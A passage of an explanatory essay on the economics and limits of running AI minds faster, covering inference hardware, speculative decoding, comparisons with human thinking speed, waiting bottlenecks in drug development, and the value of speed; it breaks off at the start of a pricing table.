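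Even a working emulation would probably struggle to compete with AI systems designed for the job. Schons estimates that the simplest kind of human simulation would need 20,000 GPUs, costing $40,000 an hour, perhaps 200 times as much as a well-paid professional. Figures in *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) imply that the same GPUs could run the 405-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 for about 145,000 users at once. An emulation would also have to copy features of the brain that evolved to control a body or to cope with the limits of living cells, but an AI developer can leave these features out.

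Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive when other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. That now looks wrong, since AI systems are already proving major theorems. A smaller network trained to imitate an emulation might be cheaper to run, but nobody knows how closely it would match the emulation's behaviour over months or years. An emulation could still be worth the money to someone who wants a particular person's judgement. For most other thinking, language models are a better guide to the cost of running a mind faster.

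### What a language model does for each token

Erdil divides the time a model takes to produce a token into four parts.

| Part | What happens | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Processors multiply and add | More or faster chips, fewer users at once |
| Memory reading | Parameters move from memory to the processors | Faster memory, more chips, fewer bits per parameter |
| Network transfer | Chips send one another partial results | Faster links, fewer users at once |
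| Fixed latency | Each operation and message takes time to start, however small it is | Fewer layers, quicker connections |

Some of these steps can overlap. A chip can read the next parameters while it calculates with the previous ones, so only the slower of the two steps adds to the total time.

When a chip serves a single user, reading the model from memory takes far longer than the arithmetic. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which can be stored at one byte each on Nvidia's H100 chip. At the chip's peak rates, reading all of them takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.07 milliseconds. The expensive processors are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

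Operators avoid this waste by batching, or producing tokens for many users together. Once the chip has read a parameter, it can use that parameter for everyone in the batch. In this example, about 300 users can share each reading before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Each user still gets a token every 21 milliseconds, at about one three-hundredth of the cost of having the chip to themselves. In *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, Steinhardt (2022) analyzes a smaller network, where processing 256 inputs instead of 1 lengthens the calculation only from 330 to about 400 microseconds.

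Goedecke compares batching to a bus service. A bus that left as soon as one passenger got on would save that passenger the wait, but it would carry far fewer people. This loss of capacity helps explain why Anthropic charges six times as much for its fast mode.

Batching helps least when the model is working through a long chain of reasoning. For every new token, the model has to read stored results from all the earlier tokens in that user's text, and users can't share these. With 100,000 tokens of text, the stored results for one user of Mistral Large 2 take up about 36 gigabytes, compared with 244 for the model's parameters, which all users share. At seven users, the chips spend more time reading stored results than parameters. Erdil calculates that reading the stored results would cost about $6 per million tokens, however many users there were. Other designs store much less, and DeepSeek-V3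 needs only about a sixth as much per token.

### How far extra chips help

To produce a token in less than 21 milliseconds, the operator can spread the model's parameters over several GPUs, which read their parts at the same time. But the GPUs must combine their results about four times in every layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so each token needs about 320 of these exchanges, one after another. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a short summary of Erdil's work, notes that an exchange by one standard method takes 30 microseconds even if the GPUs send only a single byte. At that rate, the exchanges alone would take nearly 10 milliseconds per token.

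Erdil's simplified model assumes a faster method, with one microsecond for each hop between chips. The number of hops grows with the square root of the number of GPUs. For Llama 3 70B at two bytes per parameter, the formula gives these results:

| GPUs | Tokens per second | Cost per token (lowest possible = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 154 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 235 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 162 | 14.6 |

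Using more GPUs, up to eight, speeds up token generation at almost no extra cost per token. Going from 8 to 26 makes generation about 50% faster and roughly doubles the cost of each token. Beyond 26, adding GPUs slows generation, because the extra time spent on exchanges between GPUs exceeds the time saved on reading. Erdil's full model also includes limited network capacity and longer fixed delays, which lower the top speed and make the cost rise more steeply.

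The simplified model also gives two rough laws. When the number of GPUs is the best for speed, the time per token is proportional to

(layers)^(2/3) × (bytes of parameters / memory bandwidth)^(1/3).

Speed therefore rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Doubling the bandwidth makes the model only 26% faster. In ordinary designs, the number of layers grows with about the fourth root of the number of parameters. Under the formula, speed then falls with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large runs half as fast.

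Measurements fit both laws fairly well. Google's best times for three versions of its PaLM model, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. The largest has 67.5 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the square-root law predicts it would take 8.2 times as long, and it took 8 times as long. Groq's chips have up to 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, which should make them up to 2.9 times as fast, and Erdil found they were two to three times as fast. The square-root law applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of them, so total size is a poorer guide to their speed.

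Speed would be much cheaper without fixed latency. Steinhardt considers an operator who splits each calculation into blocks half as wide and half as high, and also halves the number of users in a batch. This takes four times as many chips, each doing an eighth of the arithmetic. The chips run at half their usual efficiency on such small blocks, so they finish in a quarter of the time. The total cost is the same as before but covers half as many users, so the cost per token doubles while the speed quadruples. One copy at four times the speed would need as much hardware as eight copies at ordinary speed. If this continued indefinitely, ten times the cost per token would give a hundred times the speed.

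The speedup stops when fixed delays take up most of the time. Steinhardt allowed about 1.5 microseconds of latency for each step and estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model like DeepMind's Chinchilla could produce a token in 0.7 milliseconds, or about 1,400 per second. Erdil's full model gives a maximum of 152 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, even on newer chips and with only one byte per parameter. Most of the difference comes from Erdil's longer and more realistic fixed delays, which are more than ten microseconds for each of about 320 sequential steps.

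### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding gets around part of this limit. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model can check them in parallel, in a single pass, because they are already written down. The large model accepts tokens up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one, and the process repeats from there. The rule for rejecting guesses ensures that the final text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

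If the large model accepts each guess with probability α, and the small model guesses γ tokens at a time, Erdil's formula for the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − α^γ)/(1 − α).

Speculative decoding guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the guesses in a single pass. With five guesses and an 80% chance of accepting each one, each check yields about 3.4 tokens on average. If each guess takes a tenth as long as a pass by the large model, the five guesses and the check together take as long as one and a half passes, so the model writes about 2.2 times as fast. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% and estimated that speculative decoding could raise Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second while adding about 12% to the cost per token.

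A chain of a thousand tokens therefore doesn't always need a thousand passes through the large model. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. A small model can easily predict the end of a common phrase or a line of routine code, but it may fail at a step that contains a new idea, which the large model must then generate.

### Wafer-sized chips and current speeds

Chipmakers normally cut a disc of silicon, or wafer, into many separate chips. Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one chip. According to Cerebras (2026), the version that runs OpenAI's models has 44 gigabytes of memory right beside its 900,000 small processors, which can read it at 21 petabytes per second. That is more than 6,000 times the rate of an H100. A trillion parameters at one byte each would fill at least 23 wafers. Each wafer holds a group of neighbouring layers and passes its result to the next wafer, so a token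 needs a couple of dozen transfers between wafers instead of hundreds of exchanges between GPUs. According to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*, chips with separate memory cannot reach the fastest speeds of such machines.

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol could produce up to 750 tokens per second on this hardware, up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 53. Cerebras reports that the fast version uses the same parameters at the same precision, so the speedup doesn't come from a smaller or less precise model. Whole tasks speed up less than token generation does, by 5.6 to 6.9 times in the company's tests.

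Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) puts the fast version at 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which implies about 68 tokens per second for Fable. The two companies' standard services therefore run at fairly similar speeds.

Model size may be becoming less of an obstacle to speed. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* reports that Cerebras also runs Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, at close to 1,000 tokens per second by combining wafers with speculative decoding. Cerebras advertises 1,000 tokens per second on models with 10 trillion parameters for its next machine, the CS-4. Under the square-root law, a model ten times as large would run at about a third of the speed. Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to cost about the same as the previous machine, so some of the extra speed may come at no extra cost.

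GPUs have also become faster. On 1 October, Harris (2026) announced in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra was available at up to eight times its standard speed on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. If Astra's standard speed is similar to Sol's, the fast version produces a little over 400 tokens per second. These are all the companies' own figures, and "up to" means that typical speeds are lower.

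### Tokens per second as a multiple of human speed

An emulation's speed is easy to state because each second of computing simulates a known amount of brain time. Comparing a language model's speed with a human's is harder. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt (2023) assumes that people think at 380 words per minute and that a word averages 1.33 tokens, which makes human thought equivalent to 8.4 tokens per second. On that basis, GPT-5.6 Sol runs at 6 times human speed in its standard version and 89 times in its fastest. Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 was 5 times human speed, with a range of 0.5 to 20, though he added that paying more for each calculation could raise it to 125.

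The human rate is uncertain, but the uncertainty makes only a modest difference. People take about a quarter of a second to read a word, or 5.3 tokens per second, and using that rate would raise the two multiples to 10 and 141. A bigger uncertainty is how many tokens the model needs to do the same thinking as a person. If a person takes H hours over a job, and the model writes N tokens at v tokens per second, the model works at 3,600 × H × v / N times human speed.

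| Assumption | At 53 tokens per second | At 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| The model's tokens match a person's inner speech | 6 times | 89 times |
| The model's tokens match a person's reading | 10 times | 141 times |
| The model needs ten tokens for each token of inner speech | 0.6 times | 9 times |
| A memo takes a person 4 hours and the model 12,700 tokens | 60 times | 850 times |
| A software fault takes a person 8 hours and the model a million tokens | 1.5 times | 22 times |

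The token counts for the memo and the software fault are only illustrations. The memo's count includes 2,700 tokens for 2,000 words of text and 10,000 for reasoning. Models do well on this measure when people are slowed by things other than thinking, such as typing and looking things up, and badly when they have to write out many steps that a person would skip.

With these assumptions, the standard version runs at 0.6 to 60 times human speed, and the fastest at 9 to 850 times. METR's finding that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people fits the standard range. The conversion also assumes that the model does the job as well as the person and never waits for a tool or a reply. Steinhardt warns against thinking of a fast model as a sped-up human, because its strengths and weaknesses are different from a human's.

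The fastest version produces up to 14 times as many tokens per second as the standard one. This ratio is much more certain than either version's speed relative to a human's, because it doesn't depend on how many tokens correspond to a human thought.

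## When the outside world sets the pace

A faster mind spends less time thinking but the same time waiting, so by Amdahl's law its overall speedup can't exceed one divided by the share of the original time spent waiting. The table shows how close different thinking speeds come to that limit.

| Waiting share | Gain at 10 times the speed | At 100 times | At 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
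| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If half the time a task takes is spent waiting, the first tenfold increase in speed captures nearly all of the possible gain. At very high speeds, even tiny waits matter. A mind running at 1,000 times the speed would finish the work 91 times as fast if waiting made up 1% of the original time and 500 times as fast if it made up 0.1%, and few people know their own waiting share that precisely.

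### A measured case

OpenAI says the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol produces tokens up to 14 times as fast as the standard one. When Cerebras ran both versions on GDPval, a set of test tasks based on professional office work, the fast version completed the tasks 5.6 times as fast. Both runs used the same model, reasoning setting and software, so the difference should come almost entirely from token speed.

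Putting these numbers into Amdahl's law gives

1/((1−p) + p/14) = 5.6, so p ≈ 0.88.

Generating tokens therefore took about 88% of the original time. The other 12% was presumably spent on things like running programs and opening files. Even a chip that produced tokens instantly would finish these tasks only about 8.7 times faster than the standard version, or about 1.5 times faster than the fast version.

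The ceiling is much less certain than the measured speedup of 5.6, because "up to 14 times" is a maximum. If tokens came ten times faster on average during the test, the same result would imply a token share of 91% and a ceiling of 11.5. If they came seven times faster, the ceiling would be 24. Cerebras also sells the chips, measured the speedup itself and chose which results to publish.

Office work usually involves more waiting outside a test than in one. An agent that drafts a contract in 10 minutes instead of 56 saves the client no time if a lawyer won't read the draft until the next morning. Fixed schedules can also make the gain from speed larger. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning, and the company expects the fast model to let them fit several rounds into a working day.

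Cerebras published another comparison, using the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The fast GPT-5.6 Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. The comparison isn't evidence about serial depth, because no question depends on the answer to another. Seven copies of Fable running in parallel could have closed the gap, and with 2,500 copies either model would finish in the time its slowest question took. The two models may also write different numbers of tokens for the same question, so the ratio of their times isn't a clean measure of the hardware either.

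### A year inside for every day outside

The essayist Gwern, in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, imagines fast minds with no contact with the outside world. The chamber comes from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people go in and live through a year while one day passes outside. They think 365 times as fast as everyone else, but no message or object can reach them until the door opens.

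Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for the chamber. Someone who spends a year studying in it comes out a year older, and could have spent that year outside with fresh food, a doctor and a library. A researcher who needs one answer from a colleague, or whose hard drive fails, may have to wait months for the door to open. A group with no outside critics can spend most of the year on a mistake that a stranger would have spotted. Most services can't be provided from inside, because the customer who needs a haircut or the patient who needs a drug is outside.

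Races are an exception. A hedge fund could send its analysts into the chamber and have a year's research by tomorrow, and Gwern thinks a head start like that could be worth the few million dollars it might take to persuade a small team to go. Writing software also works fairly well, because programmers can take the code and its documentation with them, though their employer would still have to test the results in the real world afterward. The chamber would suit long computations that have to run in order, such as simulating how a protein folds, but for a job that divides easily, like guessing passwords, 365 ordinary servers could do a year's computing in a day for less money.

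An emulation running at 365 times human speed resembles someone in the chamber, but Gwern argues that four differences make it more useful.

The emulation can communicate, but how much this helps depends on how quickly the other end responds. At 365 times human speed, a web page that loads in a second takes six minutes of the emulation's time. A colleague who replies within an hour takes 15 days, and one who replies tomorrow takes a year, which is as bad as the chamber. Gwern points out that the emulation can meanwhile switch to another task or slow down to human speed. Both make the wait less wasteful, but the reply doesn't come any sooner.

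It also needs no stored food or private power station, so Gwern expects that many more minds could run fast than could live in the chamber. Whether they could depends on the price of computing. At the $40,000 an hour that Schons estimated for the simplest human simulation, a year of thought would cost about $350 million, compared with a few million for Gwern's whole team. Language models cost much less, and companies already sell their thinking by the token.

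Unlike a person in the chamber, an emulation is easy to alter or copy. jefftk notes in *The Impact of Running People on Computers* that this makes backups useful for more than protecting against errors. For example, an employer could save a copy of an emulation that had just read all the background to a case, and start each new piece of work from that copy. This saves preparation but doesn't replace outside critics, because the copies all begin with the same mistaken assumptions.

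The last difference is ageing. At this speed, an emulation could complete twelve five-year PhDs in 60 days if none of them needed a laboratory, and it wouldn't use up the best years of a human life doing so. But if Hanson is right that minds become too inflexible after a few subjective centuries, the emulation would reach that point in about a year.

The chamber has one advantage over a fast emulation because it speeds up everything inside it, including physical processes that the emulation would have to wait for. Gwern suggests using it to mature wine and cheese, or to study ageing in primates. It could also test whether a clock built to last 10,000 years really does, which would take only 28 years outside.

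Gwern's argument therefore works best for jobs in which the emulation deals mainly with other computers. When the job depends on people or physical processes, an emulation that can communicate avoids the chamber's worst delays but still faces the ordinary delays of waiting for them.

### How long a new drug takes

Drug development has more of these ordinary delays than almost any other kind of research. The table shows typical times for each stage. The discovery figure comes from *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, and the others come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). Because stages overlap, the times for nonclinical testing and the three phases of human trials run from the start of one stage to the start of the next.

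| Stage | Months | What faster thinking could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 54 | Choosing a target in the body, designing molecules | Making the molecules and testing them on cells |
| Nonclinical testing | 31 | Planning studies, writing the application for human trials | Seeing how animals respond |
| Phase 1 (mainly safety) | 17 | Choosing doses, analysing results | Recruiting volunteers, watching for side effects |
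| Phase 2 (first tests of benefit) | 27 | Deciding which patients to include and whether to go on | Enrolling patients, following their illness |
| Phase 3 (large tests of benefit) | 26 | Choosing hospitals, analysing results | Enrolling hundreds of patients, waiting for enough recoveries, relapses or deaths |
| Review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 16 | Reading the application, drafting questions | Inspections, the company's replies |

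The total is 171 months, or a little over 14 years. In a very generous case, faster thinking would eliminate all of discovery, all of the FDA's review, and the 17 months of gaps between trials reported in IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025). That would leave 84 months, or seven years. Even instant thought would therefore make the drug arrive only about twice as fast, as in the bottom row of the table of waiting shares.

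The time spent on discovery could not fall to zero. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes the usual delays in a biology laboratory, such as waiting for cells to grow, for mice to breed over many months, and for lawyers at two universities to negotiate over data. But the estimate also assumes that trials take as long as they do now, and better planning might shorten them. IQVIA regards enrolment as the largest opportunity to save time. It took 15.9 months in 2024, and software that matched patients to trials faster could reduce that.

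How long a clinical trial takes depends partly on the disease. Phase 3 trials average 33 months for drugs against infections and 58 months for cancer drugs, according to Sertkaya and colleagues. An infection usually clears up or gets worse within weeks, but a cancer trial may have to follow patients for years to find out whether they live longer.

AI has not yet made the whole process of drug development faster. The trade journal Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives the time from first human trial to approval as 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, blames longer gaps between trials and longer trials, which are partly due to slow enrolment. These figures are weak evidence about today's AI, since a drug that reached the market in 2025 usually entered trials long before capable language models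 existed.

The early benefit is a higher success rate. Roland reports that at small companies, 75% of drugs developed with AI passed phase 1, well above the rate for similar drugs developed without it. However, the sample is small, and phase 2 showed no difference. Across all companies, Sertkaya and colleagues put phase 1 success at 60%. If that rose to 75% and nothing else changed, the same number of candidates would yield about a quarter more approved drugs, but each would take as long to develop as before.

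### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, considers how much faster science could go with what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, assumes millions of copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He lists five things that would hold them back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, machines and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
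- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are inherently complex. In a chaotic system small errors grow so quickly that far more computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the way governments behave.
- Physical laws limit everything, including how densely engineers can pack a chip.

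Only some of these count toward the waiting share. A company can wait for a slow experiment or regulator, but waiting does not make a chaotic system predictable far ahead.

Amodei argues that clever agents gradually find ways around most of the limits he lists. They might replace a test on live animals with one on cells, build an instrument that collects the missing data, or help to reform the clinical trial system. He guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could make 100 years of progress in one, because too many experiments would have to go right the first time.

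Amodei's main evidence is that a few discoveries drive most of the progress in biology, and that people could have made many of them sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. The delay came from a missing idea rather than a slow experiment. But Amodei also thinks that most such discoveries are independent of one another, so people could work on them at the same time. That is a much stronger argument for more minds, or better ones, than for faster ones, and his forecast doesn't separate the effects of number, quality and speed.

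Amodei is also optimistic about clinical trials. He argues that most drugs work only slightly, and that it takes a huge study to tell a slight benefit from chance. The statistics support him on study size, since as a rule of thumb, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

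*AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo, 2026) responds to a later interview in which Amodei suggested that trials might come to take a year. Teslo objects that improving a drug's chance of passing a trial doesn't necessarily make the trial shorter. Her main example is osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle. A good test on rats predicts which osteoporosis drugs will work, so 84% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. But these trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are uncommon and researchers have to wait for enough of them. A trial can cost up to $1 billion, and only two drugs for the disease are now in late-stage development.

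Teslo's example shows that confidence in a drug doesn't shorten its trial, but it is weaker evidence against Amodei's point about strong effects. A trial of a drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need fewer patients than a trial of one that prevented a third, though researchers would still have to wait for fractures in the control group.

According to figures in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, the median new drug spends about 8.3 years in clinical development. Drugs with the FDA's breakthrough status, which requires early signs of a substantial improvement over existing treatments, take about 1.3 years less. That cuts the time by about a sixth, which is still far from Amodei's one year. Drugs that get accelerated approval take about three years less. The FDA can grant it based on an early measure such as a shrinking tumour, so much of that saving probably comes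 from not having to wait for the final outcome.

Teslo adds that AI systems need data from patients to predict which drugs will work in humans, and most of that data has to come from trials. Better predictions might eventually make trials shorter, but only after many trials have run at roughly the present pace.

Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* asks why AI would stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, when it could help to build better AI. Amodei expects AI to help with this, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than one might expect, because extra intelligence brings diminishing gains once other things are the constraint. Even if his critics are right about how intelligent AI will become, they could be wrong about the trials, since a much more intelligent system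 would still have to wait for the fractures.

### Redesigning a task to wait less

A faster mind would often do a task differently, using more thinking to avoid waiting because thinking is now quick. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this, since it assumes the task is done in the same way.

Suppose a research project takes 50 days of thinking and 50 days of waiting for experiments. Simulation could replace four fifths of the experiments, but setting up and checking the simulations would triple the thinking. At ordinary speed, the switch would lengthen the project from 100 days to 160. If thinking were 100 times faster, the project would take 50.5 days with the old method and 11.5 with the new one. That is nearly nine times faster than the original 100 days. The table of waiting shares gives a limit of two because it assumes the method stays the same.

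Simulation can replace physical tests only when it can be trusted. Engineers can simulate the airflow over a wing well enough to skip many wind-tunnel tests, but nobody can yet skip a drug trial by simulating a human body. Teslo notes that AI systems for drug development learn mostly from data on cells and animals, which predict human responses imperfectly.

Running more experiments at once also saves time, but it uses more materials. Suppose one of 64 ingredients is spoiling a cell culture, and each test takes a week. A researcher who tests half of the remaining ingredients each week can find the culprit in six weeks with six flasks. With eight flasks a week, each containing an eighth of the remaining ingredients, the search takes two weeks and 16 flasks. Testing every ingredient separately takes one week and 64 flasks. Thinking faster would hardly shorten any of these searches, because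 each round of tests still takes a week.

Clinical trials allow the same trade to some extent. A trial that follows 40,000 people for one year should record about as many fractures as one that follows 10,000 people for four. The larger trial would probably cost more and take longer to enroll, and it would miss any benefit or harm that took more than a year to appear.

Choosing experiments better reduces how many are needed or how long they take. A fast mind has time to read everything relevant and work out which result would settle the question. It may also find a measure that changes sooner than the outcome people care about. In osteoporosis, bone density responds to treatment well before the number of fractures does. But getting such a measure accepted is slow. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as a substitute for fractures in trials. Companies held the data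 separately, few people wanted to pay for something that every company could use, and the approval process was long and unclear. Faster thinking would have helped with the analysis, but that wasn't the main obstacle.

Sometimes reorganising the work removes a wait without anyone thinking faster. A drug application to the FDA normally passes from one office to the next. Under a voucher scheme for priority drugs, experts from all the offices work as a team and meet for a day to discuss the application. The agency hoped to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two, according to BioSpace's *FDA Rolls Out Commissioner’s Priority Voucher Program to Speed Drug Reviews*. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page dates the first approval to 9 December 2025, less than eight weeks after the first vouchers. Based on figures from Sertkaya and colleagues, cutting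 a 16-month review to two months would shorten the path from nonclinical testing to approval by about 12%. Few other stages contain as much time that a meeting could remove.

When a wait can't be shortened, a fast mind can work on something else. Suppose each round of a project needs a day of thinking followed by a day in the laboratory. At 100 times the speed, the thinking takes about 14 minutes, so with enough laboratories, one mind could keep 100 projects going at once. Each project would finish only about twice as soon. But the mind would complete 100 times as many projects as an ordinary person who also switched between projects during the waits. A hundred ordinary minds could complete just as many, with each keeping track of only a couple.

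## What finishing sooner is worth

The value of a result is a poor guide to the value of having it sooner, which is all a buyer gets by paying extra for speed. A company's annual accounts may be essential, but finishing them three weeks before the filing deadline earns it almost nothing. When its payment system breaks down, every minute of delay costs it money, even though the repair may take only a few lines of code.

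### Starting the benefits earlier

Economists compare payments made at different dates by discounting the later ones. At 5% interest, a dollar that arrives in a year is worth about 95 cents today. Suppose a project produces benefits worth B a year, indefinitely, once someone finishes it. If faster work brings the finish forward from year T₂ to year T₁, and r is the interest rate, the gain in present value is

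B × (e^(−rT₁) − e^(−rT₂))/r.

If a benefit of $1 billion a year starts after one year instead of five, the gain is worth about $3.4 billion today at 5% interest. That is a little less than four years of benefit because the extra years are in the future and so are discounted.

This assumes that nobody else would have produced the same result. If a rival would have finished in year two, the world gains only one year of benefit, worth about $0.9 billion. It also assumes that finishing sooner adds years of benefit. If the product becomes obsolete 20 years after its launch, whenever that is, those 20 years only start earlier, and the gain falls to $2.2 billion.

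Finishing sooner is worth far less when a result pays out only once. At 5% interest, receiving $1 million one day earlier is worth $137. Anyone who would pay much more than that to save a day must be losing something else during the delay, such as sales, a patient's health or a lead over a competitor.

### What it costs to compress a project

Long before faster minds were available, people could pay to finish work sooner, usually by doing more things at once. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, worked out what this costs when a laboratory has many possible solutions to a problem and each is unlikely to work. Edison, for example, is said to have tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. A laboratory can test its ideas one after another and stop at the first success, or test several at once and pay for some tests that turn out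 to be unnecessary.

In one of Scherer's examples there are ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of success, so the chance that at least one works is 89%. Each takes one period to test. His formulas give these averages:

| Approaches tested at once | Periods until success or giving up | Cost, in approaches tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

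The first savings in time take few extra tests. Testing two at a time instead of one saves two periods and adds half a test. Going from five at a time to ten saves only a third of a period and adds 3.4 tests. Scherer's rule is to keep shortening the schedule until the cost of saving another period equals the benefit of having the result a period sooner. If getting a success one period sooner were worth five tests, the laboratory should choose five at a time from this table.

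A faster mind changes the trade-off when the tests consist only of thinking. One mind at 4.5 times the usual speed could try the ten approaches in order and finish in one period on average, with less than half the work of ten parallel copies. The buyer could pay up to 2.2 times the usual price per attempt and still spend no more on average than on the copies. At worst, the fast mind would need 2.2 periods, while the copies always need one. The fast mind could also learn from each failure before its next attempt, which Scherer considers another advantage of working in order. The copies have an advantage when successes vary in quality, because they may produce several to choose from.

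Scherer applied the same reasoning to Richard Nelson's numerical example of developing new hardware. Working on two designs at once cost $88 million on average, compared with $84 million for working on them one after the other. With four designs, the averages were $96.5 million and $78.2 million, so working on them all at once cost 23% more.

Economists later looked for the trade-off in real projects. In *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) presented time-cost curves for 29 product innovations. In the book's next chapter, Mansfield and colleagues analysed what determines the elasticity of cost with respect to time, which is the percentage by which cost rises when the schedule shrinks by 1%. With an elasticity of one, cutting the schedule by a tenth raises the cost by roughly a tenth.

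David Teece's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977) estimated these elasticities for 20 factories built abroad with American technology. Finishing sooner again cost more, and the elasticity was higher for large projects and for technology that nobody had yet used commercially. Hurrying therefore seems to cost most on new work, which includes research. But these projects involved buildings, machines and ordinary people, so the estimates are only an indirect guide to the price of faster thought.

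### Races

A private buyer may value speed far more than society does. Suppose two firms are developing the same drug, which will be worth $1 million a day to patients, and the first to finish gets a patent worth $500 million in profit. A firm that is about to lose by a few hours would gain $500 million by finishing a day sooner, while patients would gain at most $1 million. Both firms may then pay for the same speedup, in which case each spends more without improving its chance of winning.

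Spending on a race to develop a drug isn't always wasteful. If the race makes the drug available a year sooner, patients gain a year of treatment. Without a race, an inventor may have too little reason to hurry, because inventors usually keep only part of the benefit of their inventions.

High-frequency trading is the best-measured race in which nearly all the value is private. At intervals of a millisecond, the prices of a futures contract and a fund that track the same index of American shares don't move together. When the price of the contract rises, the fastest firm can sell the contract and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) uses millisecond data to study these opportunities. Faster equipment raised the speed a firm needed to win them. According to the Richmond Fed's summary of the paper, the median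 opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, yet the profit from it stayed the same.

Ordinary market data record only the winners of high-frequency trading races, so economists could not see the races directly. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used London Stock Exchange messages that included the failed attempts. The sample covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015 (NBER, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*). There was about one race a minute in the shares of each of the exchange's 100 largest companies. Races most commonly lasted five to ten millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

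The average race was worth only half a tick, the smallest amount by which a price can change being one tick. Across the world's stock markets, these races add up to around $5 billion a year. Lime's *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?* puts the estimates at $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending largely on how long a contest can last and still count as a race.

Other investors pay for this. A dealer who offers to buy or sell at a posted price risks losing money to a faster firm whenever the market moves, so dealers charge everyone a wider margin. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at 0.005% of the value traded, or $50 on a trade of $1 million. Ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper for investors. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose ending them by holding an auction every tenth of a second, so that orders arriving within the same tenth compete on price.

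These firms race mostly with cables and specialised chips, and ten millionths of a second leaves little time for thinking. Faster minds could extend this race to slower decisions, such as judging what a court ruling means for a company's shares. A trading firm might pay a great deal to finish its analysis in one minute instead of two, even though having the right price a minute earlier would be worth almost nothing to the rest of the economy.

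### What AI companies charge for speed

Since early 2026, customers have been able to buy the same AI model at different speeds. Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* gives the price as $150 per million output tokens instead of the usual $25. For six times the price, customers got 2.5 times the speed and the same quality. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic cut the price of fast mode to $50, twice the standard price, with Opus 4.8 in May.

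Providers have since come to usually charge double for up to 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $40 per million output tokens at standard speed and $80 in fast mode. In July, OpenAI renamed its priority service "fast mode" and offered the same maximum speedup for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also sells the much faster Ultrafast service, as well as discounts for customers who are willing to wait. OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives the following prices for GPT-6.2 Astra:

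| Service | Price per million output tokens |
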